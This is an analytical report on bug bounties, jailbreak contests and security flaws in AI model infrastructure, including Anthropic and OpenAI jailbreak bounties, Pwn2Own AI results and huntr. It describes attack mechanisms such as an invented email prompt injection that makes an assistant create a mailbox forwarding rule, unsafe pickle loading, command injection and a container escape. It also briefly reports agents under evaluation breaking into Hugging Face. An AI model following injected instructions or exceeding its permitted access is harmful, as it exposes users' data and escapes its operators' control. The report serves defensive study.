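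Anthropic responded by opening a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could learn the method. Such a scale could help bounty programmes price jailbreaks that aren't universal, although experts could still disagree about what a model adds to existing tools.

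### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used a similar exam in at least four rounds. Three were for a particular model, and the latest is a permanent programme.

| Round | Test | Top reward | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Testing began on 29 July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Testing began on 16 September 2025 |
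| GPT-5.5 | Five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Applications opened on 23 April 2026, and testing ended on 27 July |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | A biosafety challenge set by OpenAI | $50,000 | Ongoing since July 2026 |

In the first round, OpenAI required one prompt that worked from the start of a new conversation. This was stricter than Anthropic's first bounty, which accepted methods that built up over several messages. OpenAI offered a separate $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes but also required that a successful prompt not trigger the company's moderation.

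OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Safety Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five. That should make the challenge easier, but OpenAI may have chosen harder questions. Every round required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three rounds explicitly covered prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications with OpenAI.

When OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, it gave no results from the earlier rounds and didn't say how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. OpenAI had promised the GPT-5.5 prize to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, and doubled it less than three weeks before testing ended. This is weak evidence that nobody had won by then, since OpenAI could also have decided to pay for more than one jailbreak.

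OpenAI's bounties add little to the public evidence on whether such programmes work, because outsiders can't tell whether a round had no winners or several. The company knows whether it received useful findings and may have used them to strengthen its models.

### Open competitions

Other contests admit nearly anyone and accept a much wider range of failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants competed for money by trying to make AI agents break their rules, for example by getting them to write malicious code or spread misinformation. In one scenario, a user got an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records.

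The Gray Swan contest covered 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 30. Testers of Anthropic's earlier design found one high-risk flaw for every 53,000 attempts. These rates can't be used to compare the strength of the safeguards because they count different things. A Gray Swan participant could succeed by making an agent break a single rule once, and could then reuse the same trick, while Anthropic counted distinct methods that worked on most of its questions.

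Many of the successful attacks also exploited integration flaws, because an assistant can open the wrong patient's file only if its developer has given it access. Gray Swan's later contests focus on this kind of problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has run six rounds on indirect prompt injection since late 2025 with the British and American government institutes and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

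The report comes from Reflection, which develops the Beam model and is also helping to pay for a three-week public bounty on finished agent products. The bounty is closer to an ordinary security bounty than most model contests are, because participants attack the model together with the software that gives it tools. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but as a sponsor it is not a neutral judge.

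In August 2023, the AI Village at the hacking conference DEF CON gave visitors 50 minutes each to test language models from eight developers on 21 tasks, which included getting a model to reveal a hidden number or make false claims. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. Sessions this short can show that ordinary people can make models fail in many ways, but leave little time to develop a difficult attack.

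In 2024, 495 people took part in a DEF CON bounty on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the institute paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to change because it didn't make clear the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards. This is another way to decide what counts as a flaw, in which a developer has to describe accurately what its model does but doesn't have to promise that it will never say anything harmful. The drawback is that the developer can settle a report by correcting the description without changing the model.

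### What an unclaimed prize proves

An unclaimed prize does not prove that a developer's safeguards work. Hundreds of people tried to defeat the safeguards in Anthropic's public demonstration, and none had succeeded after five days. Four of them passed every level in the next two days, so closing the demonstration earlier would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much effort a convincing result requires. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, the chance that they find none is:

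e^(−*m*)

Here *m* is the average number that a test of that length would find, and e is about 2.718. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers who spent 1,000 hours, roughly the effort reported for Fable 5 before its release, would find 0.27 on average. They would find none, and leave the prize unclaimed, 76% of the time, even if the safeguards were no stronger than those in the demonstration.

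Chance could also explain part of the difference between Anthropic's first bounty and the demonstration. At the demonstration's rate, 4,720 hours would produce no universal jailbreak about 28% of the time. Similarly, no attack on the production system answered all eight questions, but this is weak evidence that the system is better than the earlier design in the table. If it were no better, 198,000 attempts would still produce no such attack about 32% of the time.

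These figures are rough. A rate based on one discovery is very uncertain, and testers don't search at random, because they learn from their failures and from one another. An hour of an expert's work is also worth more than an hour of a beginner's.

The total number of hours can be misleading. In the first bounty, 183 active testers spent 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 hours each. In the later rounds, the four attacks that got every question answered on the earlier design took an average of 27 hours by their finders' own account, and the only one against the second system took 100. Most testers in the first bounty may have stopped before spending that long.

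Skill made a clear difference in one case. Bounty testers made 569,000 attempts on the third system in the table and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty's result was accurate, but a company that relied on it alone would have overestimated its safeguards.

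The size of the reward affects who takes part and how long they persist. Anthropic's $95,000 in rewards for its first bounty came to about $20 per estimated hour of testing, a third of what Lin and colleagues gave as the cost of a professional penetration tester ($60 an hour), and most testers earned much less than the successful ones. A top reward of $35,000 or $50,000 is more attractive, but an expert would still have a high chance of earning nothing. A state trying to build a weapon could spend far more than these rewards.

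Grading errors can make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the first bounty mostly exploited the grading. Long answers earned points for technical detail that had little to do with the harmful part of the question, and some questions had become so mild that the answers were of little use to an attacker. These reports therefore understated the safeguards' strength. In the demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question, which could have hidden a successful attack. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the two closest losing entries.

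The choice of questions affects a bounty's result even if the marking is perfect. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest. One very well-defended question can prevent anyone from winning the top prize, although an attacker might get answers to all the others and look up the missing one elsewhere.

An unclaimed prize shows very little unless the developer publishes how many people took part, how many attempts they made and how many hours they spent. With those figures, it gives a rough minimum for the effort people of a certain skill need to break the safeguards, and that minimum can be compared between versions. Even then, it can't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

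### The cost of secrecy

Participants in Anthropic's permanent programme may reveal only that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, and they may not describe the questions or the safeguards. OpenAI's confidentiality terms are similarly broad.

Critics can object that keeping findings confidential leaves other developers exposed to the same methods. A bounty could even increase that exposure if it persuades someone who would have published a finding to keep it secret for a chance at a reward.

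There is a strong case for keeping the attacks secret, because a fix for one model doesn't protect the others. But the results don't need to be secret. Anthropic has published the numbers of attempts, flaws found and hours spent without giving readers a usable attack, and OpenAI could do the same for its biology rounds.

Developers could also share what testers find with each other in private. The agreement stops testers from discussing their findings, but Anthropic reserves the right to use and share whatever they submit. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards built in response. It made no such promise to other AI developers, although it was already working with several of them on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

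## What outside researchers have found in the software and servers that run models

Safeguards that check prompts and answers don't stop someone from breaking into the server that runs the model. An intruder could copy the model's weights, read customers' conversations or replace the model with an altered one. Most of the flaws that allow this are conventional, and conventional bug hunters have found many of them.

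### The components and their usual errors

A developer who wants to use an open model usually starts by downloading a file of its weights. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the data as well as the data itself. A program that loads a pickle file runs those instructions, and an attacker can add harmful ones. This vulnerability is called unsafe deserialisation. Palo Alto Networks' *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* presents an example in which a malicious pickle file runs code through PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Formats such as GGUF and Safetensors hold data without such instructions, but the programs that read them can still have bugs. If a program copies an oversized entry into a fixed amount of memory, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to run code.

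An inference server loads the model and answers requests from other programs. NVIDIA's Triton does this for large companies, while Ollama lets people run open models on their own machines. LiteLLM passes requests to many models. These servers often don't check requests carefully enough, so they may insert a stranger's text into a system command or fetch data from any address a stranger supplies.

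Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which cloud companies rent to many customers at once. Each customer's programs may run in a container, which separates them from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU, and parts of it run with full administrator rights. If the Toolkit accepts a setting from inside a container without checking it, a customer could take over the whole machine.

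A vector database stores text as lists of numbers, so an application can find passages close in meaning to a user's question and add them to the prompt. These databases can have memory errors, and some owners leave them open to the internet without a password. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that many installations of Chroma, a popular vector database, are open in this way, and that Ollama is also very commonly exposed.

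A training cluster links many GPU machines to work on one model. It may use the same model files and container software as servers that run models, and so have the same weaknesses. Entrants in the contests described below attacked individual programs rather than working clusters. One was Megatron Bridge, which converts models between Hugging Face's format and NVIDIA's. Its flaws included path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to make a program reach files outside the folder it should stay in.

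A flaw that lets one customer reach another's data is among the worst a shared cloud platform can have. Many findings from Microsoft's second Zero Day Quest were of this kind, caused by weak identity checks or poor separation between customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* (2026).

Systems for testing models need protection too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

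### Huntr's bounty for open-source AI software

From 2023 to 2026, the huntr platform paid for reports of flaws in open-source machine-learning software. Adam Nygate founded it in 2020 as a bug bounty platform for open-source projects in general. Protect AI, which sells security for machine learning, bought it in 2023 and restricted it to AI. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, took it over in 2025.

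Huntr paid both the people who found flaws and the maintainers who fixed them. By July 2024 it had more than 15,000 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI warns of increasing security risks in open-source AI* (2024). Its report that month listed 20 critical flaws. Another report, covered in SC Media's *AI bug bounty program yields 34 flaws in open-source tools*, included three critical flaws and 18 of high severity.

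In *Poster*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) give preliminary results from a study of 6,427 huntr reports on AI and other software. The most common flaw in AI projects was path traversal (11.3%), followed by faulty access control (7.6%), denial of service (5.9%), command injection (5.5%) and stored cross-site scripting (4.2%). All five are familiar from ordinary web applications. About 72% of the AI flaws were rated high or critical.

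Only 50.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating had a fix, compared with 99.7% of flaws in other software. Ayala and Garcia attribute the difference to the difficulty of writing patches for AI projects. But the reports on other software dated from September 2021 to September 2023, and those on AI from September 2023 to February 2025, so maintainers had more time to fix the older flaws. Huntr also changed owners between the two periods. The AI figure may also leave out unannounced fixes.

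A fix helps only if users hear about it. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the AI flaws with CVE numbers were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, which many automatic security alerts rely on. They attribute this partly to a backlog at NIST, which runs the database.

### The AI category at Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a bounty programme owned by Trend Micro. Contestants prepare attacks in advance and have 30 minutes to make one work. ZDI buys any new flaws and passes them to the companies responsible, which normally have 90 days to release a fix before ZDI publishes the details. If someone has already reported a flaw, or the company already knows about it, ZDI calls the entry a collision and pays less.

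Pwn2Own added an AI category at its Berlin contest in May 2025. Entrants had to run their own code on the target, so a prompt injection that only changed a model's answer would not have counted. The table below adds up the daily results in Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). It leaves out coding agents, which the contest added as targets in 2026.

| Target | What it does | Berlin 2025 | Berlin 2026 |
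|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Serves models | 5 of 7 entries worked, 4 of them collisions: $90,000 | Not offered |
| Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to GPUs | 1 of 1 worked: $30,000 | 2 of 3 worked: $75,000 |
| Redis | Stores data, including vectors | 1 of 1 worked: $40,000 | Not offered |
| Chroma | Stores vectors | 1 of 1 worked: $20,000 | 1 of 1 worked: $20,000 |
| pgvector | Adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database | No entries | No entries |
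| Ollama | Runs models on the user's machine | No entries | 1 of 1 worked, a partial collision: $28,000 |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to models | Not offered | 3 of 3 worked, 1 a collision and 1 a partial collision: $65,750 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on a desktop computer | Not offered | 2 of 2 worked: $60,000 |
| Megatron Bridge | Converts model files | Not offered | 4 of 4 worked, 1 a collision: $42,500 |
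| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Stores data for AI applications | Not offered | 0 of 1 worked |
| **Total** | | **8 of 10 worked: $180,000** | **13 of 15 worked: $291,250** |

In 2026, nobody attempted the other two infrastructure targets, llama.cpp and NVIDIA's Dynamo. The AI categories, including coding agents, accounted for $496,250 of the contest's $1,298,250 in prizes, or 38%, up from about 17% in 2025.

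Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin* lists 12 AI attempts in 2025, nine of them on Triton, while the daily results list ten, seven of them on Triton. Both sources give the same $180,000 total and list Qrious Secure's attack on Triton as the only one on that target that was new to NVIDIA.

Across the two years, 21 of the 25 entries in the table (84%) worked. A typical attacker's success rate could be different, because contestants choose their targets and usually enter only when they have an attack ready. The table also leaves out entries that contestants withdrew, sometimes because the attack had stopped working.

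A failed contest entry, like an unclaimed jailbreak prize, is weak evidence that a product is secure. The only attempt to break into Oracle's database in May 2026 ran out of time. In October, a team from VinSOC broke into it at Pwn2Own Ireland using five previously unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026). Another contestant there gained control of LiteLLM, which three teams had broken into in Berlin five months earlier.

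### Zeroday Cloud

The security company Wiz held its Zeroday Cloud contest in London in December 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft as partners. The contest offered up to $4.5 million for flaws in cloud and AI software, with individual rewards of $10,000 to $300,000, according to SecurityWeek's *$320,000 Paid Out at Zeroday.Cloud for Open Source Software Exploits*.

Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) lists 13 attempts, of which 11 succeeded, five against Redis, three against PostgreSQL and one each against MariaDB, Grafana and the Linux kernel. Researchers earned $320,000, about 7% of the money available. The Linux attack earned the most, $40,000, because it let a program escape from its container.

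None of this money went to entries in the AI category, which covered Ollama, the Container Toolkit and another inference server, vLLM. One researcher tried to break into vLLM and one team tried Ollama, but both ran out of time. Wiz says one of these attacks would have exposed companies' private models, datasets and prompts.

The contest is still relevant to AI, because AI products store data in Redis and PostgreSQL and run on Linux. Anyone who breaks into one of these databases could read the conversations or documents in it. But all three are general-purpose programs, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI software is less secure than other software.

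### Two flaws in NVIDIA's software

After Pwn2Own's organisers named Triton and the Container Toolkit as targets in the AI category, NVIDIA responded by assigning four engineers to examine them before the contest. The engineers found more than 20 flaws. This account comes from *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, 2025), a talk by two executives of FuzzingLabs, a French security company that competed in Berlin.

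FuzzingLabs found that Triton inserted the name of a model into a system command without checking it. Someone who could ask the server to load a model, including over a network, could therefore put their own command in the name, and Triton would run it. This flaw, called command injection, is one of the most common in Ayala and Garcia's data.

The company demonstrated the attack on 16 May 2025 and received $15,000 instead of the full prize, because NVIDIA already knew about the flaw. NVIDIA rated the flaw critical, at 9.8 out of 10, and released a fix in September, at least 108 days after learning of it. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz don't say how many Triton servers attackers could reach.

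Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. When a container starts, the Toolkit runs a small program with administrator rights to connect it to the GPU. That program accepted a setting from the container that specified which extra code to load. With a three-line configuration file, a customer could put malicious code in a container and have the Toolkit run it outside the container, with control of the entire machine.

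Wiz won $30,000 for this flaw, which became known as NVIDIAScape. An attacker would first need to run a container on the target machine, which is easy to do on a cloud service that rents GPUs to the public. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz estimate that about 37% of environments have the Toolkit, which suggests how many the flaw could have affected, though not every installation would have run untrusted containers.

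These results are rare evidence of how far the flaws found by staff and outsiders overlap. Four of the five successful attacks on Triton used flaws NVIDIA already knew about. But those four attacks may have all used the same flaw, while the fifth, by Qrious Secure, combined four flaws. The whole contest produced seven new AI flaws, so all four of Qrious Secure's were probably new. NVIDIA's engineers may therefore not have found most of the flaws that the contestants did.

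NVIDIA published 17 CVE records in August 2025 and five more in September. Much of the contest's benefit may therefore have come from the internal search it prompted, for which the organisers paid no prizes. In 2026 NVIDIA became a sponsor and supplied its own category of targets, according to TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business security division.

### Ollama and a report that nobody checked

Between October 2024 and February 2025, the company FuzzingLabs found seven flaws in Ollama and reported them through huntr. Several of the reports went unchecked for months.

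One of the flaws could expose a user's login token. Ollama downloads models from an online registry and sends the token to prove the user's identity. A malicious registry could redirect the download to another address, and Ollama would send the token there too. Whoever received it could use it to access the victim's private models.

FuzzingLabs reported this flaw in December 2024, and huntr left it untriaged. Later, another company's automated code scanner produced what FuzzingLabs considers an identical demonstration, and that company's proposed fix received the number CVE-2025-51471. FuzzingLabs' earlier report may have done little to get the flaw fixed. This account is one-sided because huntr's explanation for the delay isn't public.

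The team also planned to attack Ollama at Pwn2Own. Four weeks before the contest, it found that a malformed model file could make Ollama write past the end of a block of memory. The team had nearly turned this into a working attack when, two weeks before the contest, Ollama's developers rewrote much of the code and removed the flaw. They didn't announce a security fix and may not have known they had fixed a vulnerability.

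Users were safer as a result, but FuzzingLabs lost its entry. Trend Micro notes that frequent updates make Ollama a risky choice for contestants, who can spend weeks on an attack that the next version breaks. This may be one reason no contestant targeted it in 2025, although it was popular and often exposed.

In 2026 a team called Out Of Bounds broke into Ollama by exploiting two flaws, one of which was already known but still unpatched. Trend Micro says many of the Ollama servers on the internet already let strangers use or alter their models. This attack would also have given access to the machine running Ollama.

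### Who pays for shared code

Thousands of companies can use an open-source component without any of them being responsible for it. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* note that the maintainers are often volunteers who work alone or in small teams. They rarely have money for a bounty, and a company that uses their code has little reason to pay for a search for vulnerabilities that will benefit its competitors equally.

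Security companies have provided much of the money instead. Protect AI and later Palo Alto Networks financed huntr, and Trend Micro runs Pwn2Own. Wiz organised Zeroday Cloud with three cloud providers that depend on the software the contest covered. This support can end when a company's plans change.

Huntr stopped accepting new reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026. It now holds competitions to attack AI agents in environments it controls, but still pays bounties for flaws in model file formats. Huntr says a major reason for the change was to spare maintainers the work of checking reports. Its new owner also wants to use the platform to improve its own AI security product.

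At the end of July, huntr froze every report it hadn't finished processing. It said it would pay nothing more for those reports and promised to keep them private. Keeping them private prevents attackers from learning about the flaws from huntr, but maintainers may not learn about them either unless the researchers resubmit them elsewhere. Huntr advised projects to move to other channels, such as GitHub's free reporting service.

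The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, says in *huntr.com discontinued* that it stopped accepting reports from huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Researchers can still report flaws to Apache directly, but Apache pays no bounty. Google's open-source programme and the Internet Bug Bounty have also paused at times because of the surge in AI-assisted reports.

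Contests fill only part of this gap. The 2026 Berlin contest offered 13 AI targets, all fairly well known. A small library would be unlikely to be included, even if hundreds of AI products used it. The contests are also becoming harder to enter. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, announced a limit of 80 entries and required contestants to have previously earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, although the organisers reserved up to ten places for newcomers.

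Even if someone pays for a report, nobody may be available to fix the flaw. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well language models find software flaws, found that in 2026 Google took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser. Most flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers remained unfixed. Google has paid staff and full control of Chrome's code, while a volunteer may have to put a job and family first.

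AI tools could make this imbalance worse, because they make it easier to find flaws but do less to help people agree on repairs. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, found that reports of bugs discovered by AI received less follow-up. Those reports may have been less important or less accurate, so maintainers weren't necessarily ignoring good ones. But a company that pays only for discoveries is likely to add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Huntr's payments to maintainers addressed this problem, though about half of the AI flaws in Ayala and Garcia's data still had no fix.

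### Bounties and publicity

Huntr provides the strongest evidence that an open bounty can find many flaws in AI infrastructure. It accepted reports from anyone and covered software that no contest included. But the detailed accounts come mostly from security companies, and some of the most serious findings were entered for prizes and also served as publicity.

Some companies that look for flaws in AI software also use the work to promote their products or services. Wiz earned $70,000 of the $180,000 awarded for AI targets in Berlin in 2025. It also organised Zeroday Cloud, and ended its account of that contest by inviting readers to arrange a product demonstration. FuzzingLabs ended its talk by advertising a course on attacking Ollama. DEVCORE, which won the Berlin contest, says in *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026) that its research will feed into a paid service for finding flaws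 in clients' products. It won with attacks on Microsoft software, not AI infrastructure, but had a similar commercial reason to compete.

TrendAI, which organises Pwn2Own, also has a commercial interest. It says its customers receive protection an average of three months before the rest of the industry, because it can block attacks while the software's makers are still fixing the flaws. Trend Micro says that nine filters, some of them for flaws in LiteLLM, had been released by 19 May 2026, three days after the Berlin contest. These filters can protect customers from real attacks, but they are most valuable when the makers are slow to release patches.

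Findings can be accurate even when the researchers have commercial motives. At Pwn2Own, the organisers watch each attack and the maker of the software can check the flaw. The daily results also include failed attempts, such as Wiz's on Triton, which a company could leave off its own website. A company's account of how it found a flaw, or how many customers were at risk, has no comparable check.

The Pwn2Own prize seems to have affected where FuzzingLabs looked for flaws and how hard. The company was already studying Ollama four months before Pwn2Own announced its AI category, but it began a full audit as soon as it saw the list of targets. The prize can't have been the whole reason, because eight people took part in the early research and the company won $15,000, less than $2,000 for each of them.

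## How red teams and bounty programmes work together

A hacking contest for outsiders can prompt a company's own staff to look for vulnerabilities, as happened at NVIDIA before Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025. A red team's findings also help its employer decide what to pay outsiders for. Few companies describe in detail how the two kinds of work inform each other, and fewer publish results.

### Where the work changes hands

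A red team's work can shape the scope of a bounty programme. Google's first AI bounty rules, from October 2023, for example, cover all six types of attack on its AI red team's list. The rules group them under five headings, combining backdoored models and poisoned training data as ways of manipulating a model.

Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, announced the programme and described the guidelines as a list of what Google wanted researchers to look for. They also mentioned the public red-teaming event held at DEF CON that August. They didn't say which finding led to which rule, so the main evidence of the red team's influence is the match between the two lists.

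Companies often test a product with their own staff first, then invite a small group of outsiders, and only then open a bounty to everyone. Anthropic, for example, invited 405 people to attack its classifiers before it opened a demonstration to the public. Salaried testers can remove easy flaws that would otherwise each earn a reward, and a private round gives triage staff practice they may need, because reports tend to arrive in a rush. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch.

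Once a researcher reports a valid flaw, staff can look for the same mistake elsewhere. They are better placed to do this because they can search the source code. The researcher may also have little reason to continue, since a programme could treat a close variant as a duplicate. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman recommends giving bounty reports to an AI agent and asking it to find related flaws in the rest of the code. His advice draws on the company's own practice.

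He also recommends writing a regression test for each confirmed flaw, which developers rerun after later changes to check that the flaw hasn't returned. A test for a prompt injection needs many attempts with varied wording, and it has to run again whenever the model changes, even if the application's code hasn't.

### One report from start to finish

The email assistant can show how these steps fit together. The company, the flaw and the numbers in this example are invented.

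Before release, the red team imitates a scammer who can only email the user. Hidden instructions in the email make the assistant forward invoices to the scammer. The product team responds by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends any message. The red team tries again and fails. The company then writes bounty rules that accept any attack in which a stranger's text makes the assistant disclose private data.

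Thirty invited researchers test the assistant for a month, and the company fixes the flaws they find before opening the programme to everyone. Three weeks later, a new researcher reports that hidden instructions can make the assistant create a forwarding rule in the user's mailbox, which then automatically sends every future invoice to the attacker. The assistant never asks for approval because staff had required it for the "send" tool but had not realised that a mailbox setting could also send mail. The attack worked in 13 of the researcher's 20 attempts.

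Triage staff repeat the attack in a test account, succeed 11 times out of 20 and find no earlier report of it. They pass the finding to the product team, which changes the assistant to require approval before it changes any mailbox setting. This fix works even if the model still follows instructions from strangers. The company also sends the transcripts to the model's supplier, which can use them in training.

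The red team now looks for variants. It lists every tool that can move data out of the account and every place where a stranger can leave text for the assistant to read. Using the list, the team finds two more flaws. The assistant can share a folder without asking, and it follows instructions hidden in calendar invitations.

An engineer turns the original report into a regression test. A script puts the email in a new test account, asks the assistant for a summary and checks the mailbox for a new forwarding rule, rather than relying on the assistant's account of what it did. Before each release, the script runs this test 100 times with ten different wordings and records how often the assistant tries to create a rule and how often it succeeds. After a model update five months later, the assistant tries much more often. The approval step still blocks every try, but the company now knows that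 it depends more heavily on that one safeguard.

The company also adds mailbox settings to the examples in its bounty rules. In its next exercise, the red team starts with a forwarding rule already in place, to see how long the defenders take to notice it.

### OpenAI's plan of November 2026

OpenAI's plan combines a new internal security sprint, outside specialists and higher bounties. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* reports that researchers from Cathedral Systems, a young security company, will join OpenAI's staff for the sprint and use its models to look for weaknesses. Help Net Security adds that short bounty campaigns will have separate bonus money for researchers who test newly launched features.

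OpenAI was already combining red teaming with bounties in March 2025, when it raised its bounties and brought in another security company, SpecterOps, to attack its corporate, cloud and production systems continuously, according to SecurityWeek.

OpenAI has published results from an earlier sprint, but accounts of its size differ. Asianet Newsable says the company assigned a quarter of its product engineers to it. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says a quarter of its developers were to set aside some time for it, which would be a much smaller commitment. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which appears to describe the same sprint, says a total of more than 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

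The sprint grew into what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, a system in which AI agents do much of the work of finding and repairing flaws. The agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws and try to reproduce each finding in a temporary, isolated environment. They then identify the team responsible and draft a repair. People review the more consequential changes. The system adds existing vulnerability reports to the agents' findings after the search and before validation. These presumably include bounty reports, so a researcher's report and an agent's finding about the same flaw should go through the same check for duplicates.

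OpenAI identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running system. Not all of the other findings were false, because some tests could not run properly at first. After this validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments they received, and OpenAI later reversed 0.53% of the repairs.

These figures suggest that the system is good at filtering and routing findings. But they come from OpenAI, which sells the models involved and doesn't say how many findings the percentages are based on or estimate what the agents missed. The figures also don't separate bounty reports from other findings.

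A hand-over can fail near the end. OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had added to the code had not reached its running systems. A bounty programme that closes a report when an engineer approves the patch could therefore leave users exposed. OpenAI lists independent retests of deployed repairs among the Factory's benefits, but its workflow description calls the software that would run them a "proposed custom integration". It had expanded such checks after a small trial, but did not yet let them reopen a case automatically.

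The earlier sprint has some self-reported results. The higher rewards are in force but too recent to judge, and the work with Cathedral and the next sprint are still only planned. OpenAI has not shown that combining red teams and bounty programmes finds more flaws than spending the same money on one of them.

Outside testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found ways to attack ChatGPT Agent by combining several flaws, with some help from the agent itself. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. CAISI already had a working relationship with OpenAI, so the company might not act as quickly on a stranger's report.

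### Salesforce and 0DIN

Salesforce, which makes business software, began with a bounty open only to its employees. The target was Agentforce for Developers, a tool that helps programmers write code. In *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, Cha, Lugo and Tan describe a cash prize for the report that scored highest on bias, safety and privacy. Some employees examined whether the tool might give weight to a customer's gender when writing code to predict purchases.

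The company's Responsible AI & Technology team then looked for areas the reports hadn't covered well. It wrote its own prompts to test for problems such as falsehoods and privacy failures. It worked with the product team and AI researchers to narrow these broad subjects to risks that mattered for this tool, including toxic output, leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups. It then tested again and added safeguards. Salesforce also hired an outside firm to attack the tool. Cha and colleagues advise companies to give such a firm examples of good and bad test prompts, and to check samples of its work during the project.

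Salesforce reports that the new safeguards reduced problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%. It doesn't say how many prompts it used, or whether the same prompts had guided the repairs. Staff also did further testing before they added the safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure how much the bounty contributed. The winning report came from a product vulnerability engineer, who already did security work.

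Mozilla's 0DIN pays researchers for attacks on AI models and turns their reports into probes, which are automated tests that repeat an attack on other models. 0DIN is not tied to one developer, so a report about one company's model can become a test for its competitors' models.

0DIN used such a collection for its first-day count of old jailbreaks that still worked on Claude Fable 5. Rerunning old jailbreaks is a quick way to compare models, and it could reveal an old flaw that has returned. But a developer could train a model to resist the collection without making the model much harder to break for an attacker who adapts. 0DIN's figures also don't show how many flaws developers fixed because of the probes.

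### Why outsiders find more

Maillart and colleagues tested a theory that each researcher brings a slightly different mix of skills and habits, and therefore tries things that others would not. They used public records of rewards from 35 HackerOne programmes up to February 2016. The number of flaws found in a programme grew roughly as:

*h*^1.10

Here *h* is the number of researchers taking part. By this formula, twice as many researchers would find about 2.14 times as many flaws. Recruiting more people may not cause the whole increase, because a large company with many flaws may attract more researchers.

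Researchers who had already found several flaws through a single programme became much less likely to find another, and higher rewards for later flaws did not make up for this. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the expected payoff fell as *k*^−0.45, where *k* is a flaw's position in that person's series of finds, so at the tenth flaw it was only about 35% of its level at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slowly, which gave researchers good reason to move to another programme.

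A programme's rate of discovery also declined with time, roughly as *t*^−0.4. If a typical programme found 100 flaws in its first week, it would find about 40 in its tenth and 21 in its fifty-second. Some programmes did not follow this pattern. Twitter's rate, for example, stayed almost constant. Competition seems to explain part of the decline. In the study's simplest model, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing programme.

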